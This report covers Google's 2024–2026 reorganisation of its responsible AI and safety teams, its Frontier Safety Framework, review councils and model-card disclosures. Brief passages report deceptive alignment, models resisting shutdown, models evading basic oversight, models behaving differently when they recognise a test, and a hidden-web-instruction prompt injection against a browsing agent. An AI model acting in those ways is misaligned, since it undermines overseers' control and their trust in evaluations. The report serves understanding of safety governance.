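On 18 April 2024 Pichai told employees that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research were moving to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He added that other responsibility teams had recently joined Trust and Safety. The move put the Responsible AI researchers back under the same executive as the people who built Google's main language models. Jeff Dean had led both groups until the merger a year earlier, and Hassabis now led them.

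### What moved and what stayed

Pichai began his note by announcing that all model-building work in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind. Google Research still had teams doing this work a year after the merger. He said the move would put Google's most compute-intensive work in one place and let product divisions know where to go for models.

Google Research continued to work in three fields: computing systems, including quantum computing; the foundations of machine learning and algorithms; and applied science and society. Manyika still oversaw the division, with Yossi Matias under him as its dedicated leader. Its researchers on computational photography and on-device AI also moved to a new division that combined Android and Chrome with Google's own hardware.

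Pichai wanted Google to be the best at releasing accurate, trustworthy and transparent AI products, and said the changes would affect how the Responsible AI teams worked at "crucial points in the development cycle". He did not name the teams that had already moved to Trust and Safety, but they presumably included most of RESIN, which Google had split up in January.

The responsible AI work was divided between Google DeepMind, under Hassabis, and Trust and Safety, under Kent Walker. Some accounts described the two transfers as one. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that responsible AI teams "across the business" would move under Google DeepMind, and in May Google wrote that it had "consolidated" its responsible AI efforts. The work stayed divided. Laurie Richardson of Trust and Safety signed the foreword to the responsibility report that Google (2025) published in February 2025. A year later she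 shared the foreword with Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, according to AI Magazine (2026).

Pichai was probably responding to Gemini's image generator in April, though he did not mention it. In a late-February note to staff that NPR (2024) reviewed, he had promised "structural changes", better launch processes, thorough evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a product to find its weaknesses). The April note contains nearly the same list. This explains the move to Google DeepMind better than the move to Trust and Safety, because RESIN's reviewers had changed divisions before the images appeared.

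### Which teams, and under whom

Pichai did not name any Responsible AI team, leader or new manager. Marian Croak's group, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, did the responsible AI work in Google Research, and its members had publicly described several of its teams.

One of the teams was Technology, AI, Society and Culture (TASC), whose members ranged from computer scientists to social scientists. In *Responsible AI at Google Research*, Wilcox (2023) described the team's research on how AI affects people in different cultures, including fairness tests designed for the global south. TASC also developed methods to account for disagreement among the people who label training data. Two people may disagree about whether a sentence is offensive, for example, and taking only the majority view loses the opinions of smaller groups.

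Another team specialised in product design. In *Responsible AI at Google Research*, Çakmakli (2024) called it a design consultancy for product teams across Google. The team had helped create MakerSuite, a tool that has safety filters and is used to build prototypes with language models. With the sociologist Ellis Monk, it released a scale of skin tones that Google used in Search and Google Photos to check whether image software worked for people with darker skin. It was also funding and helping with a dataset of African-American English at Howard University, because speech recognition is less accurate on average for Black speakers than for White speakers.

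The group also did adversarial testing, another name for red-teaming. Google Research's *RAI-HCT Highlights*, a list of the group's posts, includes one from November 2023 on adversarial testing of generative AI.

It is not clear that all of these people moved. *Marian Rogers Croak*, a 2026 profile by NCWIT, a US organisation for women in computing, gives her title as Vice President of Human Centered AI and Foundational ML at Google and does not mention Google DeepMind. Foundational machine learning was one of the three fields that Pichai left with Google Research, so she may well have stayed there. An undated author page, Tech Policy Press' *Vinodkumar Prabhakaran*, places a co-leader of TASC at Google Research, but it may be older than the move. If both stayed, Google DeepMind received some of Croak's researchers but not Croak herself, and at least part of the work on AI and society remained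 at Google Research.

Most of the work that Croak's Responsible AI teams had described was product responsibility work. Reuters' *Google consolidates its DeepMind and Research teams amid AI push* (2024) described the teams as focused on "safe AI development", which could suggest that they worked on the risk of losing control of AI. DeepMind's own researchers did that work and were already in the unit.

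### Why being close to the models might help

Pichai gave the reason for the move in half a sentence. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024), published the same month, makes a fuller argument and describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini. It starts from the Collingridge dilemma, an old problem in technology policy. People understand a technology's dangers best after it is in wide use, but by then it is much harder to change.

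Faults in a language model are easiest to fix during training. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as they train it. If a test shows that one checkpoint gives more biased answers than the last, they can change the data or the tuning and try again. A reviewer who first sees the finished model can recommend a filter, a warning or a delay, but asking for different training means asking for weeks of work to be redone. Weidinger and colleagues therefore argue that evaluations during training can influence a model more than those just before release. They add that early tests only help if researchers have already worked out which measurements on an unfinished model predict harm later. Some of Croak's teams did this sort of research.

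They give an example from Google DeepMind, where reviews of early models that handled both images and text showed that the lab needed better ways to measure bias across the two. Researchers then adopted and built new tests. One type shows the model a photograph of a person and asks about something the picture doesn't show, such as the person's level of education. A model that answers anyway may be relying on a stereotype.

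The image generator's failure in February is the kind of mistake the April move could plausibly prevent. A researcher who studied representation and could test the model while engineers were tuning it might have tried historical prompts before the public did. This is a guess, because nobody outside Google knows who was consulted.

Weidinger and colleagues make a second argument for putting product responsibility work and frontier safety research in one unit. They found that tests for familiar harms, such as bias and privacy, share methods, infrastructure and institutions with tests for emerging ones, such as help with biological weapons. Separate teams would have to build much of this twice. But sharing methods doesn't guarantee that both kinds of work get equal attention.

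Three of the paper's 19 authors worked at Google Research, so people in the two divisions were already testing models together before the teams moved. The shared reporting line mattered more for authority than for cooperation. While Croak's researchers and the developers had different bosses, the researchers had to persuade the developers to act on their results. Under Hassabis, one chain of managers could assign researchers to a model and tell its developers to act on what they found.

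The move was also less useful for some of the teams' work. A consultancy that advises Search and Photos on design gains little from sitting near the people who train Gemini, and it could lose touch with the product teams it was set up to serve.

### What Trust and Safety was for

A team working close to the model cannot catch every risk, because many risks depend on how a product uses the model. Google's example was that a creative tool for artists and a scientific tool for natural disasters can have very different risks. The team that runs an application may also have more control over the setting in which it is used than the model's developers. Google said it was investing in AI testing at Trust and Safety, where the former RESIN reviewers could examine products before and after launch.

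Pichai also wrote that Google was standardising launch requirements for features that use AI. This could matter more than either transfer, because employees said most ethics reviews had been optional, while a standard requirement applies to every feature, whether or not its builders want advice. Pichai did not say how strict the requirements were, who could waive them, or which team would write or enforce them, though Trust and Safety was the obvious candidate.

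Pichai claimed that the two transfers would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". They did simplify the division of work, since Google DeepMind was now responsible for the model and Trust and Safety for testing products. But the two reported to different executives, and each could still blame the other if an unsafe answer came from both a badly tuned model and a weak product filter.

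### Whether reviewers can object to their own managers

The objection to the move is that people who report to the executive building a model may find it harder to tell him to stop. Suppose a researcher had found, two weeks before a launch, that a model gave worse medical advice to women. In March 2024 her managers reported to Manyika, who could not order a fix but had no stake in the launch date. By May they reported to Hassabis, who could order a fix but also wanted the model released.

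Google had tried this arrangement before, when Timnit Gebru's team and the Brain researchers both reported to Dean. Having one executive over both groups did not protect the critics on her team in the dispute over her paper, though this does not prove that the shared reporting line caused the dispute.

Companies often divide the control of risk between three groups. Managers handle the risks their own work creates, specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether the whole system works and report to the board. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that companies building the most capable AI need internal auditors, but warns that senior management can capture them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists what keeps auditors independent: a direct line to the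 board or its audit committee, separation from product and safety teams, protection from incentives tied to building or releasing models, and a waiting period before staff audit safeguards they helped design.

In Google DeepMind, the Responsible AI teams had neither the line to the board nor the separation that the same paper recommends for auditors. But they were not auditors, and they had no line to the board in Google Research either. The paper recommends keeping auditors apart from safety teams because the auditors' work would include examining those teams. By this standard, safety researchers can work beside developers as long as someone else checks the result.

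So the strength of the objection depends on whether the people who moved were meant to improve models or judge them. In 2022, Jana had described Croak's group as a technical research team and Jen Gennai's as an operations and governance team. Google moved the researchers to Google DeepMind, which built the models, and most of the reviewers to a division that did not build them. This split is the best defence of the April arrangement, although Pichai did not make that argument.

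The defence is incomplete because Trust and Safety did not have the main say over the models themselves. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* had reported that Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council was responsible for ethical reviews of Google's most advanced models, including Gemini. Weidinger and colleagues describe the council as a panel of senior Google DeepMind experts. The researchers who tested a model, the panel that reviewed it and the engineers who built it therefore all worked for Hassabis.

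Pichai did not discuss any of this in April. He ended his note by asking employees to be more focused in how they "discuss and even disagree", and told them that Google was a business and not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics. He also said that open discussion was important to preserve, and he clearly meant discussion of more than technical problems. But Google's AI Principles began with a protest over a military contract, which was about both ethics and politics. An employee with a similar complaint in 2024 would have had to guess whether Pichai would see it as open discussion or as political debate.

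Google's closest answer is a test called an assurance evaluation. Developers run their own tests throughout training to see how a model is improving. Before deciding whether to release a model, Google runs separate assurance evaluations on the most important safety subjects, using prompts that the developers have never seen. Developers who knew the prompts could train the model to answer those correctly while it still failed on similar ones. Google tells outside developers who build on its models that a group outside the model development team should run assurance evaluations and that access to the data should be strictly limited.

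Hidden prompts make a test score more trustworthy, even when the testers and developers share a boss. They are much less help to the person who has to report a bad score. Testers "outside the model development team" can still work inside Google DeepMind, and the test does not determine who decides what happens after a failure.

Outside evaluators address that problem better, because Hassabis could not affect their careers. By May 2024 Google had given the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to some of its most capable models. In August 2026, more than two years after the April move, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test in which outside evaluators, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, could examine one of its smaller models using questions kept secret from Google.

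When news broke that Google DeepMind's responsibility team would move to global affairs, some inside the company feared that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Moving a team away from the people who build the models doesn't make it independent if its new managers have interests of their own.

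### October 2024: the Gemini app joins the same unit

On 17 October 2024 Google moved the team that made the Gemini app, its consumer chatbot, into Google DeepMind. The app had been part of Knowledge and Information, Prabhakar Raghavan's division, which was also responsible for Search and Ads. Mobile World Live's *Google moves Gemini AI team to DeepMind* reported that Sissie Hsiao, who led the Gemini app team, would report to Hassabis. Raghavan became Google's chief technologist, and Nick Fox took over his division. The Assistant teams that worked on devices and the home moved to Platforms and Devices.

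In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) again argued for bringing teams closer together, saying that putting the app team beside the model builders would improve feedback, get new models into the app faster and make post-training more efficient. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of data, when developers teach it how to behave towards users. Much of a chatbot's safety comes from this stage, including when it refuses a request and how it handles a question about a child's illness. Better feedback from the app could improve safety as well as speed, but Pichai did not mention safety in the note.

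By the end of the year, most of the work on Gemini and its safety had come under one executive:

| Work on Gemini | Executive in March 2024 | Executive at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Building the models | Demis Hassabis | Demis Hassabis |
| Consumer app | Prabhakar Raghavan | Demis Hassabis |
| Research on fairness and social effects | James Manyika | Demis Hassabis, for the teams that moved |
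| Model safeguards and AGI safety research | Demis Hassabis | Demis Hassabis |
| Product testing and abuse prevention | Kent Walker | Kent Walker |

The October move removed a check that was unrelated to the ethics teams. While the app belonged to another division, Raghavan could in principle refuse to give his users a model that behaved badly. He and the head of Google DeepMind would then have had to settle the matter or take it to Pichai. The check was not strong, since nothing public shows that Raghavan ever refused a model, and the image generator launched while the app was under him.

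After October, Hassabis was responsible for the model, the app that millions of people used it through, and much of the research into whether either was safe. He could delay a launch for safety reasons without negotiating with another division, which was an advantage if he was willing to do it. But a delay would also hurt him more than before, because a late model would now hold up his own product. Below Pichai, Trust and Safety was the main internal check on the Gemini app from outside Hassabis's reporting line.

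## How safety work was divided inside Google DeepMind, 2024 to mid-2026

Several groups under Demis Hassabis shared the safety work on Gemini. Anca Dragan's AI Safety and Alignment organisation trained Gemini to behave safely and studied severe risks. Helen King's AI responsibility team worked on ethics, reviews and some of the testing. Dragan's and King's groups each did some frontier safety work and some product responsibility work. Google DeepMind also had its own security and privacy specialists, and panels of senior staff reviewed projects and releases.

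### Dragan's organisation

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, described three parts of the organisation:

- the AGI safety team, the main group at Google DeepMind working on technical ways to reduce existential risk
- Gemini Safety, which handled safety training for the current Gemini models
- Voices of All in Alignment, which looked for ways to align a model with people who hold different values and viewpoints

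The AGI safety team had two parts. AGI Alignment studied how to understand and supervise advanced systems. Frontier Safety worked on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's rules for models with dangerous capabilities, and developed and ran tests for those capabilities. Rohin Shah led the team with Dragan, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, was the team's executive sponsor. By 2026 Shah headed the team.

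Keeping Gemini Safety separate made it less likely that urgent work on Gemini would crowd out the AGI safety team's research. Because another group was training Gemini, the AGI safety team could stay out of that work, and for some years it deliberately did. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that the team had avoided Gemini's current priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor guides to future risks.

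The team produced mostly papers, tests and tools for other researchers, and some of the results were discouraging. For example, by 2024 the team had tried debate between two AI systems, with language models as both debaters and judges. When the debaters had information that the judge lacked, judges who heard a debate did significantly worse than judges who were given the information. When there was no such gap, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. Shah and colleagues suspected that the judges were the problem, because the debaters' arguments seemed quite good.

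The team had also invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into pieces that people can try to interpret. The autoencoders mostly failed on practical tasks. The interpretability researchers then moved most of their effort to other methods, including probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity as it runs. They helped build probes into Gemini's defences against misuse.

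By July 2026 the whole team had moved closer to the product. Shah and Farquhar describe the field as "fully in the midgame". They think current models are probably similar to the future systems that could greatly speed up AI research, so progress on aligning Gemini may carry over. They also want to prepare for the possibility that near-future Gemini models will drive that research. In a new area called Deep Alignment, the team picks projects that should still be useful for later systems, then works with the Gemini teams to put the results into the model.

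This work is slow. Shah told Robert Wiblin in an interview that making a model means satisfying something like 100 constraints, and that a change meant to improve safety has unexpected effects on the others. Safety researchers therefore need a lot of help from the people who run the training, which supports the case for keeping the two groups close. But this is the team's own account, and researchers whose managers had pushed them towards product work might explain the shift in much the same way.

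### Helen King's team and the security staff

Google DeepMind has published much less about King's team, the group of about 90 people later due to join global affairs. Shah and colleagues say they worked with the unit's ethics and responsibility teams on *The Ethics of Advanced Assistants*, where the AGI safety researchers helped with value alignment, manipulation and persuasion. King co-chaired the council that reviewed Google DeepMind's projects, so her staff probably prepared many of its reviews. The team also tested whether Gemini could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

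The security and privacy specialists worked on limiting misuse of released models and on identifying the capabilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need tighter security. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* gives AI agents as an example of a privacy risk, because they help users continuously and may collect and misuse their data. The specialists aimed to develop privacy-preserving methods and adapt them for Gemini with the rest of the unit.

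The groups shared responsibility for the most important documents. In April 2025, Four Flynn, a security executive, signed a post on AGI safety with Dragan, Shah and Legg. In September, Flynn signed Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement of a new Frontier Safety Framework with King and Dragan. AGI safety researchers also worked with Google's wider security teams to build systems that monitor the AI agents the company uses internally.

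### The councils

King chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council with Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer. Its members evaluated research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, and advised research and product teams on the highest-impact work. Belias (2024), Google DeepMind's head of product policy and partnerships, described the council in nearly the same words in slides from September 2024. The council is probably DeepMind's old Institutional Review Committee under a new name, since the committee did a similar job and Google DeepMind calls the council "longstanding".

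Google DeepMind describes the council's members as evaluating and advising. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added that they monitored emerging risks and reviewed ethics and safety assessments. These descriptions do not give the council the power to stop a release. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, another Google DeepMind body, the Launch Review forum, "approves model releases".

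The forum approves releases, so it can presumably refuse one. Google did not name the forum's members or say whether the council's advice was binding on them. The council could perhaps stop a release by persuading the forum or by taking the dispute to Hassabis. An objection from Ibrahim would be hard to ignore, and some people may well have belonged to both bodies. But this influence depends on who holds the posts, and a formal veto would put the council in a much stronger position.

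Legg led a separate AGI Safety Council. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the council as analysing the risks of AGI, recommending safety measures and working closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council. Legg was also the executive sponsor of the AGI safety team, so although he knew the subject better than almost anyone else at Google, he was not an outside judge of the team's work.

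The AGI Futures Council operated at a higher level, with members from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board of directors. It made recommendations on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including technical safety. Google did not say that the council had a role in deciding whether to release particular models, or that any safety team reported to it.

### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

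Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers only the most serious harms. Bias, privacy and most other product problems come under Google's other rules. Version 3.1 of the framework, published on 17 April 2026, is in force in mid-2026.

Staff first work out the main ways in which a model could lead to severe harm, then define the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Each such minimum is called a Critical Capability Level. A model reaches the level for weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. It reaches another level, for AI research, if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

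Version 3.1 also has lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can learn enough about its deployment, and get around basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

Testers then run early-warning evaluations to see how close a model is to each level. They do a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. They aim to give the model tools, computing power and other help, because a determined user will do the same. For later versions, they use a lighter check of the model's abilities to decide whether to repeat the full assessment. For AI research, staff can also look at how much AI has sped up Google's own research, because Google does not expect outsiders to try harder than it does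 to automate that work.

Each Critical Capability Level has an alert threshold set slightly below it to leave time for a response. Without this gap, a model might cross the level between two assessments. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff analyse how close it is to the level and make a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If the model still seems far from the level and the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead.

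Safeguards are either security measures or deployment measures. Security measures stop someone from stealing or altering the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each threshold, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it and closing accounts.

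Finally, staff estimate how much risk is left. If the model has reached a Critical Capability Level, they must also write a safety case explaining why the risk is now acceptable, so that others can assess the argument. External release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees.

A model that reaches a misuse level needs deployment safeguards before external release, but Google can keep developing it and using it internally without them. This makes sense because Google expects misuse mostly from outsiders. For AI research and misalignment, the requirement also covers high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. A model that could undermine human control might do so before its release.

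A more debatable rule lets reviewers conclude that releasing a Google model adds little risk if a rival has already released an equally capable one with weak safeguards. This is sound reasoning for a single release, since an attacker who can use the rival's model gains little from Gemini. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Google DeepMind partly acknowledges this problem, writing that some safeguards are much less useful unless the whole industry adopts them.

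### How the Framework changed

Google DeepMind has published four versions.

| Version | Date | Main features or changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Capability levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Stronger security recommendations, more detail on safeguards, and a section on deceptive alignment |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A level for harmful manipulation, attention to models that resist shutdown, and more oversight of internal use |
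| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Tracked Capability Levels, tighter security for misuse levels, and one combined category for AI research and misalignment |

Deceptive alignment means that a model appears to follow its designers' wishes while pursuing something else. Shah and Farquhar say that Google DeepMind was the first company to include a section on misalignment in such a framework. They consider version 2.0 a particularly important update because it clarified which safeguards they would expect at each level of danger.

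Version 3.0 covered loss of control in more depth. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the new version addressed models that might try to stop people from switching them off or modifying them. The AGI safety team also investigates apparent cases of such behaviour. In one case that looked like self-preservation, the researchers found that ambiguous instructions explained the model's behaviour.

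The tighter security in version 3.1, which Google DeepMind calls Security Level 2+, adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Possible measures include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response.

The first version contained no commitments, as its authors acknowledged in 2024 after commentators pointed it out. They argued that the science was too young for commitments and that what mattered was whether the work happened. They had tested Gemini 1.5 and thought the tests were enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. Version 3.1 is firmer, because it allows external release of a model that has reached a threshold only if the remaining risk is judged acceptable. Google can still revise the rules, and much of the assessment depends on judgement.

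It still isn't clear who makes that judgement. Version 3.1 describes Google DeepMind's governance in three sentences. A policy researcher's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new thresholds but objected that outsiders could not tell who can block a deployment, how escalation works or what happens when teams disagree. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* similarly criticised the frameworks of five developers, including Google DeepMind, for sometimes lacking "clear decision authority".

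The unnamed "governance function" is most likely the Launch Review forum, although Google does not connect the two in either document. Lawyers were also involved. When Google DeepMind released version 2.0, Tom Lue, its general counsel and head of governance, spoke for it in Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025).

More people became involved as the Framework grew. In 2024 Shah and colleagues were proud that their small team had led the strategy for all of Google, which puts its models into many products. Two years later, Frontier Safety work was spread across a very large number of teams. Version 3.1 refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". A wider effort can cover more risks, but a named decision-maker then matters more, because a team that finds a problem has to know whom to tell.

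### One model from training to release

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when version 3.0 of the Framework applied. The table covers the model from training to public use. "Stated" means Google or its researchers identified who did the work on Gemini 3, and "inferred" means the entry is based on a group's general responsibilities or Google's usual procedure.

| Step | Who acted | Basis |
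|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Gemini Safety, in Dragan's organisation | Inferred |
| Tests on unfinished versions | Gemini's developers and safety staff | Inferred |
| Tests of stealth and situational awareness | AGI safety team | Stated |
| Tests of cyberattack skills and manipulation | Partner teams of the AGI safety team | Stated, but without team names |
| Tests of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | AI responsibility team | Inferred |
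| Outside testing | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others | Stated |
| Review of ethics and safety assessments | Responsibility and Safety Council | Inferred |
| Approval of the model | Launch Review forum | Inferred |
| Adversarial testing of products | Trust and Safety | Inferred |
| Approval of each product | Reviewers of applications, including central risk experts | Inferred |
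| Monitoring after release | Trust and Safety, with product and security teams | Inferred |

The order is approximate, because several of these steps overlap and Google repeats some tests for later versions. The AGI safety team and its partners conducted the risk assessment for the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cyberattacks, machine learning research and manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment.

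These tests can mislead. When the AGI safety team evaluated Gemini's alignment, it found that the model could behave worse if it recognised that it was being tested, because it took the test to be measuring strategic ability. A bad result may therefore exaggerate the danger, though in other cases a model may behave better because it is being observed. Reviewers have to interpret the scores, which is another reason it matters who they are.

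Trust and Safety gets involved mainly when the model becomes part of a product. In 2025, Google's Content Adversarial Red Team ran more than 350 exercises on text, sound, images, video and AI agents. The Novel AI Testing team evaluated new kinds of system, such as advanced agents. Google did not say in its report which part of the company either team belonged to, but it was probably Trust and Safety, because Google had announced in 2024 that it was investing in AI testing there.

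Some risks appear only at this stage. For example, a version of Gemini that can browse the web in Chrome might open a page with hidden instructions to buy something. Google added a second AI model that blocks actions that don't fit the user's request, and a person has to confirm payments. Testing Gemini by itself would not show whether those protections work.

The Launch Review forum decided whether to approve the model, and other reviewers decided whether to approve each application that used it. If Trust and Safety found a fault in an application, it could press for a better filter or a delay. But if the fault came from the model, Trust and Safety would probably need Google DeepMind to retrain the model, and the forum might already have approved its release.

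### Where the boundary blurred

Weapons testing is the clearest example of frontier safety work outside the AGI safety team. Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is one of the first severe risks in the Framework, but King's responsibility team ran the tests for it. In October 2024 Shah and colleagues described running dangerous-capability tests as part of their own Frontier Safety group's job. In their 2026 overview, they credit partner teams with the tests for cyberattacks and manipulation but don't name a partner team for the weapons tests. It isn't clear when King's team took on this testing, or whether the two groups shared it for a time.

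It is efficient for one team to do both product responsibility and frontier safety testing because the two share methods, as Weidinger and colleagues had found. Product responsibility testers check that Gemini follows Google's existing rules against dangerous content, for example by refusing a request for instructions to make a poison. Frontier safety testers measure how much the model could help a person who got past the refusal.

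It also meant that some of the people measuring the danger were outside the organisation that trained Gemini to be safe. If Dragan's staff had trained the model to refuse weapons questions and been the only ones to judge the result, they would have been checking their own work. King's team gave a second opinion, although it too was under Hassabis.

Manipulation also concerns both product safety and severe-risk work. A chatbot that flatters someone into a bad purchase is an ordinary product problem, but a model that could systematically change beliefs in high-stakes settings may reach a Critical Capability Level. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published research on manipulation using human volunteers. The researchers randomly assigned people to a comparison group without AI, an explicitly steered model or a model without explicit steering. They measured people's attitudes before and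 after, and what they did afterward. The results can inform both a rule for the Gemini app and a threshold for severe risk.

Dragan's organisation did product responsibility work. Within it, Gemini Safety trained current models, and Voices of All in Alignment dealt with differences in values and viewpoints, which Marian Croak's researchers had also studied.

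## What Google published about its models' safety, 2024 to 2026

When Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams in April 2024, he promised employees "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". He was referring to Google's managers, whose decisions outsiders rarely see, but outsiders can check what Google publishes about each model. They can do this mainly through the model card, which describes how the developer built and tested the model and where it falls short. A technical report covers the same ground in more detail. For the most capable models, the most important part of these documents is the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

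### What Google had promised governments

By mid-2024 Google had promised governments three times to publish this kind of information (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). At the White House in July 2023, it pledged to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the best models of the time, including the results of dangerous-capability tests as far as it could responsibly disclose them. In October 2023 it accepted a voluntary G7 code that calls for public reports on what advanced systems can and cannot do. In May 2024, a month after Pichai's note, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.

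Two of the Seoul commitments became important a year later. Under the first, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under the eighth, they explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risk. A company could meet the eighth commitment by saying that no government had tested its model, but not by declining to answer. Companies could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets, but were still supposed to share them with their home government, which is the United States for Google. The commitments were voluntary, and no country enforced them.

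### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google published no safety results. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that the word "safety" did not appear in Google's announcement.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release, including with assurance evaluations, and that more safety information was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested it.

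The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, who had previously held the same job in Marian Croak's responsible AI centre, explained the delay. TIME reported that she called Gemini 2.5 Pro an "experimental" release. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card once it had collected feedback and was ready for a full launch. But days earlier Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

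Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. In the card, Google wrote that it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, and that the report for the 2.5 series would follow once the series was generally available. It also wrote that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". He said Google might not have finished testing its most powerful model before releasing it, or might have adopted a policy of holding back results until every user had the model (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He also worried that one report per model family would leave out versions that Google later tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can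 behave very differently from the original. Google said that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

On 28 April, 34 days after releasing the model, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included dangerous-capability results. It had found "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, though not yet dangerous ones. Google also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Doshi's account implies that Google completed the dangerous-capability tests before the release, in which case it withheld the results for those 34 days. Releasing the model before completing the tests would have been a more serious failure.

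The dispute resumed in August, when the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Hassabis. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted 60 signatories, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. They include members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, among them Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and the Bishop of Oxford. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign.

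The signatories argued that calling a model experimental did not excuse Google from its obligations, because a model that anyone on the internet can use is deployed "in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to do three things:

- define deployment as the point when the public can use a model
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models
- name the government agencies and outside testers involved in each release, with the dates of their tests

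Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It said its models underwent rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It also told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google had given the institute the model only after releasing it on 25 March, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the release decision.

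PauseAI's background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accuses Google of breaking the spirit of the first commitment and explicitly breaching the eighth. That distinction seems right. The words "as appropriate" in the first commitment leave a company plenty of room to decide which outside tests it needs before a launch. The eighth is harder to get around, because reporters had asked Google directly whether governments were involved and Google took five months to tell them. Google's reply in August defended the quality of its testing, but the complaint was mainly about disclosure.

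### Release by release

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the documents for all its models but often doesn't show when they first appeared. It gives no dates for Gemini 1.0, which Google released in December 2023, or for Gemini 1.5. For most later models it gives only the date of the latest update. Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025, although its first card came out in April, three weeks late.

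The update dates are still useful for newer models, because a card last updated on the day Google released the model must have been public by then. TechInformed dates the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 19 February 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* dates the release of that model, one of Google's faster and cheaper "Flash" versions, to 13 August. Both dates match the list.

| Model | Release | Model card | Days between | Dangerous-capability results |
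|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | February 2024 | Undated | Unclear | Published in June 2024 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024, as an experiment | By 15 April 2025 | At most about four months | None by mid-April 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Added on 28 April, after 34 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 | Yes, in a separate report |
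| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 0 | Relied on Gemini 3 Pro's results |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | Same month | Relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's, plus new cyber tests |
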